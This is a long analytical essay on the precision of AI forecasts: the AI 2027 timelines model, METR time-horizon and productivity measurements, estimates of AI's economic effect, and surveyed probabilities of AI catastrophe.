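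The critique supports the forecasters on this point, since titotal could find a nine-month error because they had published their code. Nobody can check an unexplained hunch in this way. However, a model also makes a hunch look like a measurement. Lifland acknowledged that the write-up did not prominently state how much it relied on non-obvious choices of inputs. An explicit model improves on a hunch if its author marks which inputs come from data and which are guesses.

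### A good result from a faulty model

Despite these faults, AI 2027 has done well so far. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo measured progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August the group updated that figure to between 70% and 90%. Most AI forecasters had expected much slower progress. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on SWE-bench Verified, company valuations and the estimated speed-up of AI research lagged behind it.

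The 65% figure is less exact than it looks because it varies with how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the scenario placed a milestone 24 months after publication, a steady pace of 84% would put it at 29 months and a pace of 58% at 41 months, so the choice of average alone can move the date by a year.

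Whether time horizons were growing as fast as forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the erroneous graph on the website.

These results provide little evidence about the equations, which didn't produce the scenario's dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The timelines model was developed alongside the story and served mostly as a check on it. The scenario's success is therefore better evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement, and for the value of taking fast trends seriously, than for any particular formula.

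The early results also can't distinguish the disputed curve from a plain exponential. Starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon grows 4.7-fold in ten months if the doubling time stays constant and 5.2-fold under the accelerating formula. METR's measurements are much too noisy to show that difference. After 40 months, the horizon would be about 118 hours on the exponential curve and more than 200 years of work on the accelerating one.

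Correcting a model's errors doesn't necessarily make its forecast more accurate either. The August update calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. If the somewhat harder superhuman coder followed within about a year, the faulty model's median of August 2027 would be closer to the actual date than the corrected median of November 2029. Errors that push a date in opposite directions can cancel, and one accurate forecast isn't enough to show whether they did.

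### Rebuilding the model

The group replaced both models in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the replacement, a single model of "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. The model allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and it follows AI from automating coding to matching the best human researchers at choosing research directions. The group says that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

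Rebuilding the model made their median date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because they changed how they represented AI's contribution to research. They report that the modeling changes shifted their views more than all new evidence about AI since April. A median that can move by several years when forecasters revise their modeling assumptions is too uncertain to state to the month, and hardly precise enough to state to the year. "Around 2030, quite possibly several years earlier or later" would be a fairer summary than "November 2029".

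Lifland moved the new model's date for the automated coder back a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. He moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He would have made a larger correction to the old model, because the group had tested it less thoroughly. A simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, has only eight inputs and gives about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, so the similar date is weak confirmation.

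#### Three anchors

The August 2026 version uses three methods to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. The first extrapolates METR's time horizons, as before, but nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. The second extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. The third extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

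The forecasters give most weight to the speed-up, and a simplified version of this method takes only three numbers. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the extra speed is 1. The method assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speed-up of 20. The extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows change one input at a time.

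| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Final speed-up | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The full model's median case gives a final speed-up of 32, and using that figure hardly changes the forecast. This insensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters' requirements once differed 80-fold. The method's weak point is its estimate of the present speed-up. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The waiting time runs from about one year to nearly four, depending on which estimate of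 the present speed-up is right.

#### Whether the agreement is independent

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him basically the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He treated the pace of the AI 2027 scenario as a fourth method, which pointed to a date between mid-2027 and early 2028.

If the methods' errors were unrelated, their agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose each date has a typical error of two years. The average of three dates with unrelated errors would have a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is still 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add almost no precision.

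The errors are probably closely related. The same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have picked values that confirmed its existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simplified model's results before setting his speed-up inputs. All three methods also use the same model of computing power and research, and the same burst of progress in 2026 raised time horizons, reported speed-ups and revenue. If the trends all stall for one reason, such as a shortage of chips, the three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

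With the August forecasts, the group also states that all its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It had never before made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and some members had assumed there would be none. Forecasts that allow for governments or companies slowing AI down would give later dates.

### Error in the measured time horizon

Even the most data-driven of the three anchors starts from an uncertain measurement. METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. This works well when the model fails many of the longer tasks, but as models improve, few tasks remain that they can't do.

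METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the estimate was difficult because the task collection had few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long people would take on many of them.

The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is about 25 months of progress, and at 3.5 months it is nearly 13. The model's predecessor had a time horizon of about five hours, so the data barely rule out no progress at all. Cotra thinks that progress had clearly been fast but that nobody should take the specific number literally.

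In January 2026 she predicted a longest 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. That range fits inside the error range of the single measurement published a few weeks later. A forecast this narrow can resolve as right or wrong on the published figure, but that figure may differ from the true time horizon by more than the width of the forecast's range.

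Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The gap between tests and real work also adds doubt. According to METR, software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. A timeline model that treats a long time horizon as the ability to replace programmers has to allow for this gap, and the size of the allowance is a guess.

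### Choosing which trend to extend

A forecaster also has to choose a start date for the trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three doubling times for METR's time horizons: about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR updated its estimates early in 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the most recent models. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about ten a year, compared with 3.3 at the 210-day doubling time.

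Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 extended a time horizon of 12 hours at each of these rates:

| Trend window | Doubling time | One month of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run | 210 days | April 2028 | April 2032 |
| 2024 | 185 days | January 2028 | July 2031 |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | July 2027 | early 2030 |
| Most recent models | 3.5 months | March 2027 | March 2029 |

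The choice of window moves the first date by about a year and the second by three. A short window responds quickly to real change but also to noise and one-off jumps. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that progress in 2025 might be fast enough to reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, but it wasn't. A forecast that the trend would flatten was also wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and published a likely future path, which the next model released exceeded.

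#### One acceleration or several

Different measures also place the acceleration at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained for such conditions.

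A line through the best model at each date can hide what individual companies are doing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. OpenAI led the field for a while after its acceleration, so the combined line bent in 2024 as if the whole field had sped up. Someone who also counts Anthropic's later acceleration may conclude that progress has sped up twice, though each company sped up only once.

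The distinction affects forecasts because it suggests different causes. If Anthropic's faster progress came from adopting a training method that OpenAI had used earlier, a forecaster might extend the new rate but should not expect it to keep rising. If it came from AI doing AI research, the rate should rise further as AI improves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study of Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. A milestone 24 months away at the old rate would be 12 months away at twice the rate, but the range gives 8 to 18 months.

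Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

#### A sevenfold break

The sharpest disagreement over trend windows concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers calculate it before they train the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards.

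In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A single straight line from the first model to the last would fall by roughly 0.045 a year. A forecaster could use any of these three rates for 2027, and the fastest depends on less than a year of data from one company.

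*gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) offers an explanation that would make the fast rate temporary. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to train much larger base models, and its president described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, much of the drop comes from a backlog of progress released together, and the long-run rate lies somewhere between the two lines. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but argues that it is the simplest explanation and that METR should have included it. In August, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had listed a rumoured pretraining backlog among the things their forecasting model did not represent very precisely.

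Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and notes that loss leaves out everything a model gains from the later stage of training. The ECI shows no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction need not bring an equal gain on tests.

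A timeline model that extended the loss data from February 2026 would give much earlier dates than one that extended the ECI. A simulation that used only one of these measures would not include that difference in its range.

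## How much precision forecasts of economic impact support

Even an exact date for an automated coder would not be enough to predict how much it adds to the economy's output, which also depends on how many companies use AI, for which tasks, and how much they save on each one. Economists and consultants have published many estimates of the total effect, and the largest are more than ten times the smallest.

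### Levels, growth rates and yearly values

In 2017 the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion, higher in 2030. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, and the consultancy McKinsey valued 63 uses of generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu gives a much lower estimate, that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. TFP measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

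Several newer estimates use similar methods. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) and Anton Korinek and colleagues (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites two more, from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

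The last column of the table converts each figure to an average addition to yearly growth.

| Estimate | Made in | What the figure measures | Figure | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 2017 | level of world GDP in 2030 | up to 14% | up to 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | level of world GDP after ten years | 7% | 0.7 |
| McKinsey | 2023 | yearly value of 63 uses, with no set date | $2.6–4.4 trillion | none |
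| Acemoglu | 2024 | level of US TFP after ten years | at most 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | growth rate of TFP for ten years | 0.68 points a year | 0.68 |
| OECD | 2025 | growth rate of labour productivity for ten years, in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | level of US GDP in 2035 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | level of TFP by 2030, in three scenarios | 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 |

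Acemoglu's 0.66% is a total gain over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points is a gain in every year, so the two forecasts differ about tenfold despite their similar figures. Korinek and colleagues' lowest scenario seems to match Acemoglu's total, but in six years instead of ten.

World GDP was about $100 trillion in 2022, so McKinsey's estimate equals 2.6% to 4.4% of it. A gain of that size, earned every year, raises the level of GDP once, but readers may mistake it for several extra points of growth every year.

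The last column still mixes different quantities. GDP usually rises by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, even if TFP doesn't change.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from the 1970s. It holds that if an activity makes up a small share of the economy and its cost falls, total productivity rises by roughly that share times the fall in cost. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

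productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

AI can do or speed up 20% of tasks, but companies will find it profitable to use for only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of their cost, so their total cost falls by 14.4%, and 14.4% of 4.6% is 0.66%.

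The 20% comes from 2023 ratings of which tasks a model like GPT-4 could help people do in half the time. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the chatbots and agents that most companies now use. The 27% is the average of two experiments, which found a 14% gain in customer service and a 40% saving in writing. The customer service result alone would give 0.34%, and the writing result alone would give 0.98%.

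The headline figure has changed once. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract of an early draft, in which the ceiling was 0.71%. Using 57% for labour's share instead of 53.5% gives 0.71%. Acemoglu also gives a lower estimate of 0.53%, because he expects AI to save less on tasks that are harder to learn.

### Where the larger numbers come from

The Stone Center's comparison shows how the two other teams get different results from similar formulas. Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, and the table also gives the equivalent percentage.

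| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those automated | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (26%) | 0.45 (36%) | 0.80 (55%) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

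Aghion and Bunel differ most from Acemoglu on the share of tasks exposed, which they put at three times his figure. Their share of tasks automated is 2.2 times his, their saving per task 1.5 times, and their labour share 1.07 times. The four ratios multiply to about ten.

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could take over about a quarter of current work, close to Acemoglu's 20%. Its larger total comes mainly from assuming that companies would use most of this potential. McKinsey added up the value of individual uses instead of starting from tasks. More than half of PwC's $15.7 trillion comes from people buying better and more personalized products, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts 42% of jobs as exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half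 of the activities in each.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers to a 175.1% productivity boost per task. It multiplies this by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% to get a total gain of about 20% over a decade. The calculation omits the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, and including Acemoglu's estimate of 23% reduces the gain to 4.6%. The calculation also uses the increase in output in place of the cost saving that the formula requires. If a worker produces 2.751 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each item falls by 64%, not 175%. Making both corrections reduces the gain to 1.7%.

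Other researchers use such estimates as inputs. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reviews published estimates and assumes in its climate model that AI raises TFP by 0.265% over a decade, exactly half of Acemoglu's lower estimate of 0.53%. The estimates it reviews run up to 1.3 percentage points a year, about 25 times the annual rate implied by Acemoglu's figure, so the third decimal place is not meaningful.

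### How errors multiply

Suppose an economist knows three of the factors only to within a factor of two in either direction, so that 20% could be anything from 10% to 40%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the product is smaller than 2 × 2 × 2. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the combined error is √3 times as large as a single one:

error factor of the product = 2^√3 ≈ 3.3

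If the three ranges are 80% ranges, so is the range for the product. Around Acemoglu's 0.66%, it would run from 0.2% to 2.2%.

Independence is a generous assumption. Someone who expects AI to become very capable will expect it to do more tasks, at a lower price, with larger savings on each. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the exponent becomes √(3 + 6ρ):

| Correlation between the errors | Error factor | Range around 0.66% |
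|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0.2% to 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.1% to 5.3% |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for every factor. If the differences had been just as large but each had independently gone up or down, the two totals would typically have differed by about fourfold instead of tenfold.

Several teams can also share an error without knowing it. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* all take their estimates of how exposed tasks are to AI from the same 2023 ratings, so agreement between them would be little evidence that the ratings are right. AI has improved greatly since GPT-4, which suggests the ratings are now too low.

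Acemoglu would have to know each factor to within about half a percent of its value to justify writing 0.66% instead of 0.7%. The exposed share, for example, would have to lie between 19.9% and 20.1%. A range of 0.1% to 4% would describe the evidence better, and "no more than 0.66%" is too strong a claim for a product of such uncertain numbers.

Even a wide range around the product leaves out the possibility that the formula is wrong. Acemoglu's result covers only the effects of savings on individual tasks. If AI also speeds up research, it could raise growth for decades, as some theoretical models reviewed by Karger and colleagues predict. Acemoglu's formula can't produce this with any inputs, because even setting the three uncertain factors to 100% gives a one-time gain of 53.5%, after which growth returns to normal.

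### Forecasts of AI's effect on programmers

The saving per task is the easiest factor to measure, because researchers can time people working with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), and also collected forecasts of the result.

Researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Economists and machine learning experts read a detailed description of the experiment and forecast its result.

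| Who forecast or estimated | Change in time from using AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The programmers, in advance | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% range: +2% to +39%) |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The economists expected tasks to take 0.61 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, nearly twice the forecast. An error of that size in the saving per task is consistent with the factor of two in the calculation above. The economists and machine learning experts made similar forecasts, but their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

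The estimates the programmers gave afterwards matter more for forecasting, because many later estimates of AI's effect rely on people reporting their own speed-up. These programmers had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. METR (2026) ran a survey in May 2026 on AI's value to technical workers. It called surveys useful alongside other evidence but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

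The result applies to early-2025 tools and to skilled programmers working on projects they knew very well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (with a range from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new programmers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more).

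METR considers these figures very weak evidence. Besides the programmers who declined to take part, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the programmer holds back those three tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

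*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers considered. The higher estimates deliberately use assumptions that favour AI, to show how large the selection effect could be. The best available experiment therefore gives a fivefold range for one factor in one occupation. Better AI makes the speed-up harder to measure, because even fewer people will agree to work without it.

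### Economists' own forecasts

Researchers can also ask economists for forecasts directly instead of multiplying factors. Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast average growth over five-year periods, both overall and assuming a scenario, like LEAP's, in which AI makes rapid progress by 2030. The economists gave that scenario an average probability of 14%.

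| Economists' forecast of yearly US GDP growth | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 1.2% to 5.5% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |

The economists expected slightly more growth than most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are near 2%. Their median forecast for TFP growth was 1.2% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 1%. If AI accounts for the whole difference, it adds roughly 0.2 percentage points a year, three times Acemoglu's figure and less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's. The survey did not collect ranges for TFP growth, so the economists' confidence in that forecast is unknown.

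The ranges for GDP may still be too narrow. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists' squared errors were two to four times what their own forecasts implied. If these economists are as overprecise, their range of 1.0% to 4.0% should widen to about 0.4% to 4.6% for a twofold squared error, or −0.5% to 5.5% for a fourfold one.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in the forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. Only about 5% came from differences between the AI scenarios. Nearly 79% came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16% from disagreement among economists about it. Learning today how fast AI will improve would therefore barely narrow the forecast. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, and that the survey's prominent display of historical growth rates may have pulled answers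 towards those rates.

An earlier pilot study found a similar pattern for extreme outcomes. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained when both groups were told to assume that AI progress had tripled in speed. The medians might have been quite different with a few other participants, because the groups were small and answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

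In the 2026 survey, Karger and colleagues calculated that rapid AI progress would remove about 11 million people from the US labour force by 2050, and sensibly reported "around 10 million" because the calculation was imprecise. They were less careful when they reported the economists' average probability of moderate or rapid progress as 61.4%. Individual answers varied so much that a different sample of 69 economists could easily have moved this average by three points.

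### What data centres have added to GDP

Estimates of AI's effect so far are also uncertain. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the US economy with one that had no data centre boom. In this comparison, building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices.

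Furman's simulation covers the effects of investment spending and leaves out any gains in worker productivity from AI. Investment above its earlier trend was 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that 75% of it was spent on imports, which don't add to US output. Leaving aside the model's other effects, the contribution is 1.3% × 0.25, or about 0.3%. An import share of 65% would give 0.46%, and one of 85% would give 0.2%. Small errors in the import share change the result so much because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Furman notes that the trade data suggest an even higher import share, and describes the simulation as one model, not the definitive truth.

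A year earlier, Furman had calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That figure is compatible with his much less dramatic 2026 estimate because the two measure different things. The 2025 figure is half a year's growth minus one category of spending, on the assumption that nothing would have replaced it. The 2026 figure is an estimate of how much higher the level of GDP is than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for imports and for the higher interest rates that hold back other investment.

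Forecasts of future construction are less certain still. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects investment averaging 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, based on 183 gigawatts of new US data centre capacity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast from the LEAP panel of 92 gigawatts for large data centres worldwide by the end of 2030. The horizons and definitions differ, but not by enough to explain why the US figure exceeds the global one. Furman puts current spending at about 2.5% of GDP and rising, which favours the higher projection, but even a range of 3% to 4% would be optimistically precise.

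### When the estimates can be checked

PwC's estimate and those of Korinek and colleagues are for 2030, Acemoglu's is for about 2034 and Penn Wharton's is for 2035. Official statistics will cover those years, but they will describe only an economy with AI, while the estimates compare that economy with one without AI.

Even if economists knew what TFP growth would have been without AI, apart from random variation of about one percentage point from year to year, the ten-year average would still vary by about 0.3 points through chance. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 would be just large enough. Only Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with 2.1 points a year, would be obvious by 2030.

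GDP growth is a worse test than productivity growth because more things affect it. The choice of productivity measure also matters. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two measures for the year to early 2026. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard people and equipment are working, grew by only 0.07%. One year of either measure is too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI.

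Economists can check the factors much sooner than the total. Surveys measure how much work people do with AI, and experiments measure how much it saves. Todd reports that AI assisted with about 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, while Acemoglu expected companies to automate 4.6% of tasks over ten years. The two quantities differ, since an hour with AI may save very little, and researchers' estimates of AI use vary severalfold. But the comparison suggests that Acemoglu's adoption figure was too low, years before anyone can measure AI's effect on TFP. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gathers public data for this kind of monitoring.

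A bet can specify in advance how to test an extreme forecast. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% probability. If the rise doesn't happen, that will rule out growth that fast before 2034, but it will be compatible with every estimate in the table at the start of this section.

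## Whether to give probabilities when the evidence is thin

Economists will eventually be able to check their estimates of AI's effect on growth against official statistics, but if a forecast that AI will cause human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. People put numbers on the risk anyway, and a person's probability of an AI catastrophe is nicknamed "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how these numbers reached the wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people learned for the first time that AI researchers discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more.

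### Estimates of the risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why people disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it, and had them study and debate it for eight weeks.

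| Forecast | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) |
| 2022: AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) |
| 2023: AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics) | 20% (concerned) |
| 2023: AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% (sceptics) | 40% (concerned) |

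An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap between the groups was about eightfold in the tournament and 170-fold in the later project, mainly because the later project's organizers chose people who disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

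Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts were much closer on the 1,000-year question, which also counted the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

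The forecasts changed little over eight weeks of argument. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind if companies use these forecasts. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify this to those who disagree. They see three ways to justify a probability (past frequencies, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record)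 and argue that none of them works for AI extinction.

#### No reference class

Most risk estimates rely on how often similar events, called a reference class, have happened. A car insurer can use accidents among similar drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change its estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

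The usual objection is that all events are unique in some way, yet forecasters can learn to predict them, as Mellers and colleagues found with political questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A country's exit from the eurozone would have been new in 2015, but it would have resembled other failed negotiations and withdrawals from treaties.

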